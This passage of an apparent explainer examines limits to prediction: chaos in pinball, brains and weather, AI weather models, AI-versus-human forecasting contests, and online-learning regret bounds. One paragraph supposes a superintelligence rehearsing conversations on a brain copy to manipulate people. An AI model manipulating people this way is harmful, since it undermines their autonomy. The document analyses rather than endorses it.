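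Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. AI Impacts explains that professional players catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. They gain their advantage by choosing which predictions they need to make, scoring mostly where they can predict the ball's path and keeping it away from the rest of the board.

### The argument for low ceilings

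Heninger and Johnson generalize from examples like this. To reach a goal, an agent usually has to predict how the world will respond to its actions. If the response is chaotic, no agent can predict it beyond the horizon, and plans that depend on such predictions will fail. Greater intelligence then brings diminishing returns, and there would be a low limit on what even a superintelligence could achieve.

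The statistics of a simple chaotic system may be predictable even when its exact course is not, and a superintelligence might estimate them better than people do. It might also find patterns that people have missed. But in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably, and greater intelligence cannot recover details lost to chaos.

AI Impacts' most important example of chaos is the human brain. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and sensory neurons can all behave chaotically, though not in all conditions. AI Impacts estimates that the Lyapunov time is less than a second in most cases, and infers that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would diverge from the original within about a second.

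By the horizon formula, a very accurate copy would last somewhat longer. If the Lyapunov time is half a second, a copy accurate to one part in a million stays close to the original for about seven seconds, and one accurate to one part in a trillion for about fourteen. Both times are far too short for a superintelligence to rehearse a long conversation on the copy and expect the real person to give the same answers. Heninger and Johnson think this might make people harder to manipulate.

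The argument is less secure for human behaviour than for pinball. Heninger and Johnson say it is unknown whether chaos carries atomic uncertainty up to a person's behaviour or whether some level in between averages it out. AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable, since the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic and others may have stable statistics. A confidence trickster can also manipulate a victim without simulating their neurons. AI Impacts suggests looking at how well people can already brainwash one another, which would be a more direct test, but it had not done so when it published the argument.

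The low-ceiling argument relies on the premises that chaos is common, plans need predictions, and nobody can predict chaotic systems for long. Critics reply that if these premises showed that a superintelligence could achieve little, they would also show that people could achieve little, yet people have walked on the Moon. To limit a superintelligence's lead over humans, the argument also needs the premise that humans have already found nearly all the regularities in the world, so that only noise is left. Nobody has shown this, and it would imply that human science is almost finished.

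The reply counts against inferring from chaos that a superintelligence would be close to human level in general. It doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson, who write that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to outperform humans and claim only that some do not. It also doesn't settle how much regularity remains to be found in any particular field.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that predicting further ahead often takes exponentially more measurements, but adds that people are not necessarily near the limit of what can be predicted. He reviews research on human expertise and concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. Agents may also be able to control a chaotic system they cannot predict.

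### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

If people are close to the limit of prediction anywhere, it should be in weather forecasting, so it is a good place to measure how close they are. Sotala cites a 1992 survey by Shanteau that ranks weather forecasters among the professions whose experts perform well, along with chess masters and test pilots. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right.

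Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days. That is roughly the limit of current forecasts, and a better forecaster could predict further ahead. How much further depends on the kind of chaos in the atmosphere.

In pinball, every thousandfold gain in precision adds the same number of bounces, so the prediction horizon has no upper limit in principle. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere does have such a limit. It contains motions of every size, from gusts to storms that span a continent, and errors in the small motions grow faster and spread to the larger ones. As measurements improve, the remaining errors are smaller but also grow more quickly. Researchers call this limit the "real" butterfly effect.

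Some invented numbers show why it creates a fixed limit. Suppose that errors in the largest weather patterns take 5 days to ruin a forecast, and that each time the size of the patterns halves, errors take two-thirds as long to spread to the next size up. Even an infinitely small error then ruins the forecast after

5 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 5/(1 − 2/3) = 15 days

A forecaster whose only errors are in patterns a sixteenth of the largest size already gets 13 of these days. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add only two.

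The gain from better data depends on which of the two kinds of chaos applies. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that errors in AI weather models grow at a rate of about 0.3 to 0.5 a day, consistent with classical estimates for physics-based models. If the rate is constant, the horizon formula implies that a tenfold cut in the starting error should add about 5 to 8 days to the forecast horizon, and a thousandfold cut about 14 to 23.

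Selz, Riemer and Craig tested this on 12 real weather situations with a physics-based model. They reduced the uncertainty in the starting conditions in steps, down to a thousandth of its present level. Forecasts for the middle latitudes gained 4 to 5 days in total, nearly all of it from the first tenfold reduction. That first gain is about what the simple formula predicts, and the small gain from the remaining hundredfold reduction is what Lorenz's theory implies.

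Other estimates are similar. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, put the limit "1 more week" away. A 2019 study led by Zhang found that cutting starting errors tenfold would extend skilful forecasts to about 15 days. Its coauthor Kerry Emanuel gave the horizon as around two weeks in Penn State's announcement of the study. Simulations fine enough to represent individual storm clouds give slightly longer limits, about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

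### Whether AI has broken the two-week limit

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) poses the strongest challenge to these estimates. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather and calculated how each number in the starting conditions had contributed to the error. They then adjusted those numbers slightly and reran the forecast, repeating this process many times.

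The adjustments to the starting conditions were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the current weather, but they reduced GraphCast's error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of forecasts, which Vonich and Hakim tuned over 32 days, GraphCast remained useful by a common standard until day 27.5 and was still detectably better than ordinary forecasts on day 33. If the two-week limit were absolute, no starting conditions should have produced such forecasts. These results suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly.

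Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the tuning relied on knowing the outcome. The tuning may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the weather data. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the tuned starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts improved by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

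Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the month-long horizon look less certain. They left the starting conditions unchanged and tuned GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. This reduced its error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from tuning the starting conditions. A good fit therefore cannot show whether the error came from the starting conditions or the model.

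Next they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The benefit to GraphCast from the new starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. This suggests that much of the original gain was specific to GraphCast. When they allowed GraphCast a separate correction for every day, the fit improved further, but they could not tell how much of the improvement was real and how much was overfitting. They now call their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result uncertain.

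AI weather models mostly lack the real butterfly effect, so a long forecast horizon found in such a model may not exist in the atmosphere. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran four recent models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time as they should, but the models had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of the smallest errors.

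Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this gap to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They trained 12 networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. When the training data included everything, the network showed a very similar effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

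The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps was skilful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the coarser models learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions, whose errors grow fastest.

About two weeks is still the best-supported estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes can be forecast. The estimate comes mainly from physics-based simulations, which have flaws, so the true limit could be longer.

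How far ahead a forecast can be useful also depends on what it is meant to predict. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *S2S-JEPA* that AI models do badly beyond two weeks largely because their training rewards them for predicting fine details that nobody can predict at that range. They trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather. Overall, it performed about as well as the leading European physics-based system, and it did better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. The model can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month, but it can help a farmer or a power company plan for the whole week.

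### How much room there was below the limit

Weather forecasters had quick feedback and decades of practice, but they still had not found all the regularities that could improve their forecasts. Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast well by learning from past weather alone, and one estimate was that it would take about 10³⁰ years of data. As Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out, AI models trained on about 40 years of data now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. The estimate assumed a method that searches past weather for a close match to today's, so it did not apply to other methods.

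These AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models, according to Chen and colleagues, but they usually start from the same estimates of the current atmosphere. Their better forecasts therefore come from using data that people already had more effectively, which is what headroom means.

Chen and colleagues report that AI models outperform the best physics-based ones up to ten days ahead, well inside the two-week horizon. Earlier forecasts at those ranges therefore fell short of the best possible, and how far short current forecasts fall is unknown. People could infer little from the horizon about how good the forecasts inside it were.

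Closer to the horizon, better reasoning probably helps less. Extending forecasts from ten days to about fifteen would require reducing the error in the starting conditions to a tenth of what it is today. A superintelligence might achieve part of that reduction with existing observations, since Craig and Selz see the most potential in the methods that combine observations into an estimate of the current atmosphere. The rest would require better instruments. Beyond the horizon, neither people nor a superintelligence could forecast a given day's weather in any detail, and a superintelligence's only advantage would be estimating the averages and the odds more accurately.

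## How close human forecasters are to the limit in human affairs

Weather forecasters can use physics to estimate how far ahead anyone could predict the weather. Nobody has an equation for how errors grow in an election campaign or a border dispute, so researchers have to infer the limit of prediction in human affairs from how well people, simple formulas and machines do on the same questions.

Such results can test a prediction that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They said that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argued that people's forecasts are already close to the lowest error possible. In their view, machines far outperform people at chess because fast calculation is a large advantage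 there, as it is in few real-world tasks. They gave no forecasting data to support the prediction.

The prediction is hard to score exactly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be meaningful or how much to allow for small human failings such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely do happen. If a machine beat people only by being better calibrated, people would still have had some room to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have responded to the results AI forecasters achieved in 2026.

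### Older evidence for a ceiling

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts. He reported in a 2005 book that they did barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). By 2015 he had identified a small group of people with real skill at the task, whom he called superforecasters. Their skill showed that the experts' error had been far above the minimum set by irreducible uncertainty, although the earlier results could have suggested that world events were close to unpredictable.

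A better argument for a ceiling comes from comparing very different methods on the same events. In prediction markets, people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast. Enthusiasts in the 2000s described these markets as something close to a crystal ball. The researcher Daniel Reeves recalls in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) that the hype annoyed him. He, Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and David Pennock therefore tested the markets on American football, baseball and box-office revenue in *Prediction Without Markets* (2010).

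The football comparison covered two betting markets, a poll of fans and two formulas. The simpler formula used only which team was playing at home, and the other also used each team's win-loss record. The measure was root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss, in points on the winning margin. The simpler formula had an error of 14.5 points. Adding the teams' records cut this by about 0.8 points, and the market's error was another 0.4 points lower, or about 3%. For films, the market beat a formula based on cinema screen counts and Google search traffic by 6%.

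Bettors with money at stake can hardly improve on a formula with a few inputs, which Reeves takes as a sign that there may be little left to find. But bettors, fans and formulas all rely on much the same public facts, so they could all be missing the same things. Weather forecasters missed patterns in this way until AI models found them.

Forecasts about individual lives have done worse than forecasts about football. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), 160 teams used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. The teams received thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth year, plus six outcomes at age 15 for some of the families, and predicted those outcomes for the rest. The best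 entries explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes, which included eviction, and did only slightly better than a formula with four inputs.

To learn why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They distinguish irreducible error, which comes from anything that the survey did not record or that happened after it, from learning error, which arises when a model has too few examples to find the true pattern. A better reasoner limited to the survey data could reduce only the learning error, but a neighbour or a teacher might have known enough to predict better. The competition's poor results are therefore good evidence that irreducible error is high for that data, but weaker evidence about what an agent could predict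 if it could collect its own.

### People against machines

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run the most careful series of contests between people and AI. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest. Ten professional forecasters, picked by Metaculus for their track records, answered 99 questions about politics, business, technology and other subjects. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had an hour and a half for each question and could not see the professionals' forecasts or comments. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not qualify through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

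Each side's forecast was in most cases the median of its ten members. For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

and the average over all the questions is negative when the professionals do better. The last column below translates the averages into probabilities, for a case in which the professionals gave a 60% chance to what actually happened.

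| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The bots trailed the professionals by more in mid-2025 than when the series began, but nearly all of the gap closed within a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' final lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, although professionals filled only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Parity holds only for the best bots, as a team made up of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

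The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament in which people and bots answer the same fifty or so questions. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus users put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at about 15%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), listed the Cup among the contests in which AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. Luck matters a lot in a single Cup because there are so few questions, and partway through the summer only two of the people from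 the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, uses far more questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The rest are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would appear in about 41% of samples. On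 market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system had done before.

Harford explains that on the index ForecastBench publishes, someone who always says 50% scores 50, and someone who is always certain and right scores 100. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so readers can convert it back into the Brier scores used in earlier sections.

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
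|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Clairvoyant | 100 | 0 |

Language models with no special preparation score a little over 61. Harford observes that everyone on the list is much closer to the dart-throwing chimp than to perfection. That alone doesn't show how much room forecasters have to improve, because the perfect score in the last row belongs to a clairvoyant, and the lowest achievable error could be anywhere between 0 and 0.097.

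### Objections to the parity result

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it raised fair objections. *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams did consistently better than individuals. The AI systems also answered different, later questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results from it by early December.

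The Metaculus contests are a partial answer, because the professionals in them were up to date, worked as a group and faced the same questions as the bots. In July, Good Judgment could still say that Metaculus's professionals led AI by a large margin. But the spring results, which Metaculus published in September, showed that most of that lead was gone.

A more awkward problem is that AI systems can copy human forecasts. ForecastBench gives them the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and in an earlier test one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A system that repeats the market's price is reporting its traders' judgement. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and, according to its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers.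 A week or so before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but the superforecasters' higher forecast improves the Brier score on that question by less than 0.01, and there are only about eight such decisions a year.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, measured how much entrants add to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price on the day the forecasts were due, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. This comparison is severe, because the benchmark gave entrants only an older price. Yet an entrant who resubmitted that older price would have scored 70.9 on the index for market questions, and three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher.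 ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the older price, barely above guessing, and 68.1 with it, which is still less than they would have scored by copying it.

The two entries at the centre of the dispute are exceptions. On market questions, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, beating even the due-date price by about 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points. A couple of the 527 entries should look that good through luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for these two because other people had singled them out before Dominus tested them. Copying the price cannot fully explain Cassi's result, because an entry that only copies the price never beats it. The superforecasters also had the price, and their written reasons show that they used it.

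Dominus also checked whether the 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered happened to suit them, and found that correcting for the mix of questions hardly changed their score. However, the superforecasters' published index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their 2024 forecasts had not changed. It fell because the index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. Comparing an AI score from one month with a human score from another can therefore give a false impression of progress.

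The same numbers are some evidence that forecasts could be better. On those 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market price had 0.100. If the difference is real, the traders' score was at least 0.017 above the lowest achievable, even though they had money at stake and ten more days of news than was reflected in the price the superforecasters saw.

### Whether football is a fair guide to politics

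Reeves expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting and then stop improving. He thinks most things we want to predict are "about as hard as predicting next month's weather". A game between two good teams is nearly a coin toss, and almost no method beats a simple rule that gives the top-seeded team, say, a 60% chance.

Reeves expects AI to become vastly better than people at most things, with forecasting as an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think chess is one of the rare tasks in which people are far from the limit. Reeves says a low ceiling on forecasting reveals as little about AI as the fact that no machine can master Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He also limits his claim about forecasting to the next couple of years and allows that an actual superintelligence might be different.

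Scott Alexander gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans. His reply, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), begins by explaining what the 3% means. In the football data, the market's improvement on the better formula was half as large as the improvement from knowing how good the two teams were. If even that knowledge reduces the error by only 0.8 points out of 14.5, no method will look impressive on this scale.

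He argues that this is because people design sports to be hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a contest if they already knew the winner. Nobody does this for wars or elections. The odds in even the most one-sided game might be 90–10, while the odds on a question such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month could be 99–1 or more extreme.

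Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated their football analysis on the 37% of games in which a team with a winning record met a team with a losing one. The home-advantage formula did worse on these games, with an error of 15.1 points. The markets had errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points, the fans 13.4, and the formula that used past results 13.5, so the markets' advantage over that formula was still small. Alexander did not find this convincing, and it does not refute his main point, because even a league's worst team is a professional team under the same salary cap as the others.

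He relies more on a comparison of Brier scores. Skilled forecasters in the football data beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04, while the professionals on Metaculus beat it by 0.13, about three times as much. A ceiling found in football therefore doesn't carry over to geopolitics.

The comparison shows that Metaculus questions are more predictable than football, but not that forecasts of them have more room to improve. Some of the 0.13 is easy to get, because about two-thirds of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions end in no. Someone who said 33% every time would score about 0.22, a gain of 0.03, without reading the questions. More of it comes from questions like the one about Canada. A superintelligence's advantage depends on how much of the professionals' remaining loss of about 0.12 is irreducible. A forecaster can remove most of the removable uncertainty in an easy field and very little of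 it in a hard one.

Alexander tries to estimate the remainder by analogy. He uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, where the average person and the early language model GPT-4 get about 0 and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The best AI forecasters get 30 and professional superforecasters 35, and he puts the best human team, the experienced forecasters of Samotsvety, at 40 to 50. He then asks where on the scale AI would stop if it improved on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. For each answer, he imagines a market at 50% on an event that will happen and works out the average probability the AI would give.

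| If AI's advance over the best humans equals … | AI would stop at | Average forecast for events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| the market's advance over simple formulas in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's advance over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| the advance of chess machines over human champions | 85 | 62% |

These averages sound smaller than they are. Anyone who said 54% whenever an event was going to happen, and 46% whenever it wasn't, would have to be clairvoyant. A real forecaster with the same average raises some forecasts, lowers others and is sometimes wrong. Suppose that the AI is well calibrated and moves half of all 50% questions up by d and the other half down by d. Its average forecast for the events that happen is then

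(½ + d)² + (½ − d)² = ½ + 2d²

and its expected Brier score is ¼ − d². An average of 54% gives d = 0.14, so the AI would be sorting apparent coin tosses into events with a 64% chance and events with a 36% chance. An average of 62% gives roughly 74% and 26%. The Brier score on these questions would improve by 0.02 in the lowest case and 0.06 in the highest. The whole distance between ordinary people and superforecasters on ForecastBench is about 0.04, although that figure covers easy questions as well as hard ones.

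None of the three analogies measures the floor. Alexander calls many of his inputs approximate, and some are his own guesses. The chess analogy yields by far the highest figure, but it assumes that forecasting has as much headroom as chess. Reeves denies this, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. The other two analogies assume that the next advance will be about as large as an earlier one. That is a reasonable guess unless something makes progress harder beyond the human level, as a floor just below that level would.

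Alexander also thinks that averages over all questions hide large differences between them. Whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might depend mainly on facts about AI and economics that a sufficiently good thinker could work out today. Forecasts on a question like that might have much more room for improvement than forecasts of a football match, but nobody will be able to score the answers for decades.

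### What a plateau or a crossing would show

The AI scores from 2026 are roughly what both camps expected, since both predicted that AI would improve to about the human level. They differ on what happens next: AI scores should level off if human forecasters are near the limit, and keep improving if human forecasters are well short of it.

A Brier score does not show where the floor is either. The superforecasters' score of 0.097 would be exactly the floor if every question had a true chance of about 89% or 11% and they had stated that chance each time. But they could also have scored 0.097 if a better reasoner, using the same evidence, could tell which of the "89%" events were certain to happen and which were certain not to. Checking their calibration would not distinguish the two cases, because 89% of those events happen in both.

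If an AI with the same information as the best human forecasters beat them by 0.02, that would prove they had been at least 0.02 above the floor. AI scores that levelled off near the human level would be less conclusive. AI systems learn largely from what people have written, and many of them start from market prices that people have set, so they could stall there by imitating people even if the floor were still some way below.

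A larger lead would show sooner. Metaculus's spring contest had 99 questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. On questions that start at 50%, the improvements in Alexander's three cases would add about 4, 6 and 13 points under the same scoring rule. A single season could easily detect the largest improvement but might miss the smallest, especially as most questions start further from 50% and leave less room for improvement. Six seasons of the same size would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points. If the bots were still within 1.5 points of the professionals after that, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would look correct, at least for questions that resolve within a few months.

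On Alexander's scale, AI scores have been rising by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the best systems would go from 30 in mid-2026 to about 52 two years later. That would put them far above the professionals and slightly above Alexander's highest estimate for Samotsvety, but below the lowest of his three stopping points. So two more years of scores could show whether AI clearly passes the best humans, but probably not where it stops improving.

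The benchmarks may also change in the meantime. Professionals who can follow an AI forecaster will roughly tie with it, even if it is far better than unaided people. Market prices will improve as bots trade, which will make them harder to beat and could make AI progress seem to have plateaued. In this respect the old ForecastBench sample is better than a new one, because the superforecasters of July 2024 had no AI of comparable skill to consult.

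AI may not match top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and experts told him that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters there. Questions about what an action would cause are harder to test, because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

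In one subject, AI progress, the errors of the best forecasters, human and AI, already look removable. Alexander writes that both have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one. Irreducible noise should push results above and below the forecasts about equally often, so consistent underestimates suggest a mistake in the reasoning. However, some experts doubt that anything is wrong, and the misses are not independent, since one unexpectedly fast advance can make dozens of forecasts wrong.

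## Opponents, chance and hidden information

The events in a forecasting contest, such as a border dispute, usually turn out the same way whatever probability a person or a bot gives them. The worst-case bounds on regret instead assume an adversary who picks every outcome to do the most harm. Real situations range from pure chance to determined opponents, and how easily a weaker agent can perform nearly as well as a stronger one depends on where in that range the situation falls.

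### When chance picks the outcomes

Suppose a hundred experts make predictions, and chance alone decides how well each one does in a given round. The best expert makes fewer mistakes than any other by a steady margin Δ, say one fewer every ten rounds on average (Δ = 0.1). A learner who follows the experts' records can't tell them apart at first, but eventually the best expert's lead becomes too large to be luck, and from then on the learner makes almost no more mistakes than the best expert.

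Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, proved this for a version of Hedge that doesn't need to know how long the game will last. With M experts, its expected regret against the best one never exceeds

(4 ln M + 25)/Δ

however many rounds it plays. In the example, that is about 434 mistakes. The worst-case guarantee for the same method, √(T ln M), is lower in a short game but reaches about 2,150 after a million rounds and keeps growing. The learner gets both guarantees without knowing whether chance or an adversary picks the outcomes.

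The proof divides the game into two phases. For roughly the first (ln M)/Δ² rounds, or about 460 here, noise hides the best expert, and the worst-case bound limits the damage. After t rounds, each rival trails by at least about Δt mistakes, and its weight relative to the best expert's is at most about

e^(−2Δ√(t ln M))

These weights shrink so fast that their sum stays finite even over infinitely many rounds, and so does the total regret they cause. Hedge tuned in advance for a fixed number of rounds responds too slowly to early evidence, and its regret grows with √T even in this easy case.

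Mourtada and Gaïffas also proved that every learner has a regret at least proportional to (ln M)/Δ in some such world. This limit would also apply to a superintelligence that had only the experts' records. A person running Hedge would trail even someone who knew the best expert from the start by only a fixed total, which becomes negligible per round as the rounds add up. The superintelligence's lead could be much larger if it found a way to predict better than any of the experts.

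Learning takes longer when the learner sees only the result of the option they chose. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment doesn't find out how the patient would have done on another. Researchers call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The learner has to keep retrying options that look bad, in case they were just unlucky. Suppose the game lasts T rounds and an option is worse than the best one by Δ per round on average. To cut the chance of misjudging that option to about 1 in T, the learner must try it roughly (ln T)/Δ² times, losing about (ln T)/Δ in total. Against an adversary, the best possible guarantee with K options is a total loss that grows with √(KT). Making the game a hundred times longer multiplies that square root by ten but adds only 4.6 to ln T.

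For a long time, no algorithm had the best guarantee in both cases. One earlier approach was to assume that chance was picking the outcomes, keep testing that assumption, and switch permanently to a defensive method if it failed. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, found a single rule that needs no such test. It picks option i with probability

pᵢ = 4/(η(Lᵢ − x))²

where Lᵢ is the option's estimated total loss, η is a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The learner divides each loss it observes by the probability with which it picked that option. This makes up for the rounds in which it picked something else, and keeps the estimates right on average.

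If one option is worse by Δ per round, its total loss after t rounds is about Δt higher. Since η² is proportional to 1/t, the formula gives that option a probability proportional to 1/(Δ²t). Each pick adds an extra loss of Δ, so the expected extra loss in round t is proportional to 1/(Δt), and the total over T rounds is proportional to (ln T)/Δ. If an adversary instead keeps the options nearly equal, the rule keeps trying all of them.

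The proven bounds are loose. With two options, Δ = 0.1 and the constants in Orabona's textbook *Online Learning*, the logarithmic guarantee becomes better than the square-root one only after about 1.5 million rounds. The rule does much better in practice. In Zimmert and Seldin's experiments with random losses averaging close to 0.5, it was only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. They also built an adversarial environment in which one option stayed better by a steady margin while the general level of losses changed over time. There, Thompson sampling's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, while their own rule's regret grew only logarithmically.

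These guarantees help people who face the same choice many times and soon see the result. A short program can do nearly as well for them as knowing the best option in advance would have, even if an adversary chooses some of the outcomes. The guarantees offer less protection against an opponent who watches what people do and responds. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof that no algorithm can combine the best guarantee for random worlds with the best guarantee on expected regret against such an opponent.

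### A game that no intelligence can win

In some contests, people can protect themselves from any opponent. In *matching pennies*, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the matcher chooses heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the matcher's average winnings per round are

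(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

When p is ½, the first bracket is zero, so the average winnings are zero whatever the opponent does. The *minimax value* of a game is the result a player can guarantee against every opponent, and in matching pennies it is zero for both sides. A player can achieve it by tossing a fair coin and copying the result. Even a superintelligence that knew the player's method and every past toss could not win on average unless it could see the coin or tamper with it.

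In matching pennies with a stake of 1 per round, a human who chooses heads or tails at random, with equal probability and independently each round, breaks even on average against any opponent, including a superintelligence. Humans can easily lose this protection by playing predictably. A player who chooses heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 per round to an opponent who notices. A player who chooses heads exactly half the time but switches sides after 60% of the rounds loses the same amount, because the opponent can bet on the switch.

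Unequal prizes make the right mix harder to find. Suppose that each player now collects a prize for winning, and that the matcher's prize is 4 for matching on heads while every other prize stays at 1. At the *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the matcher still chooses heads half the time, while the opponent chooses heads only one time in five. If the matcher chose heads more often to pursue the larger prize, an opponent who expected this would choose tails and win more often.

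Experiments have found that both people and AI systems drift towards their own larger prize. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that language models choose the same side almost every time in games of this kind. With a randomising tool, they could carry out a prescribed mix accurately, but some did not use it as their own prize rose. An opponent could start winning more than the equilibrium payoff after seeing relatively few of a model's choices. Great general ability therefore doesn't guarantee good randomising, and a person could hold such a model to a draw by flipping a coin.

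### How badly people randomise

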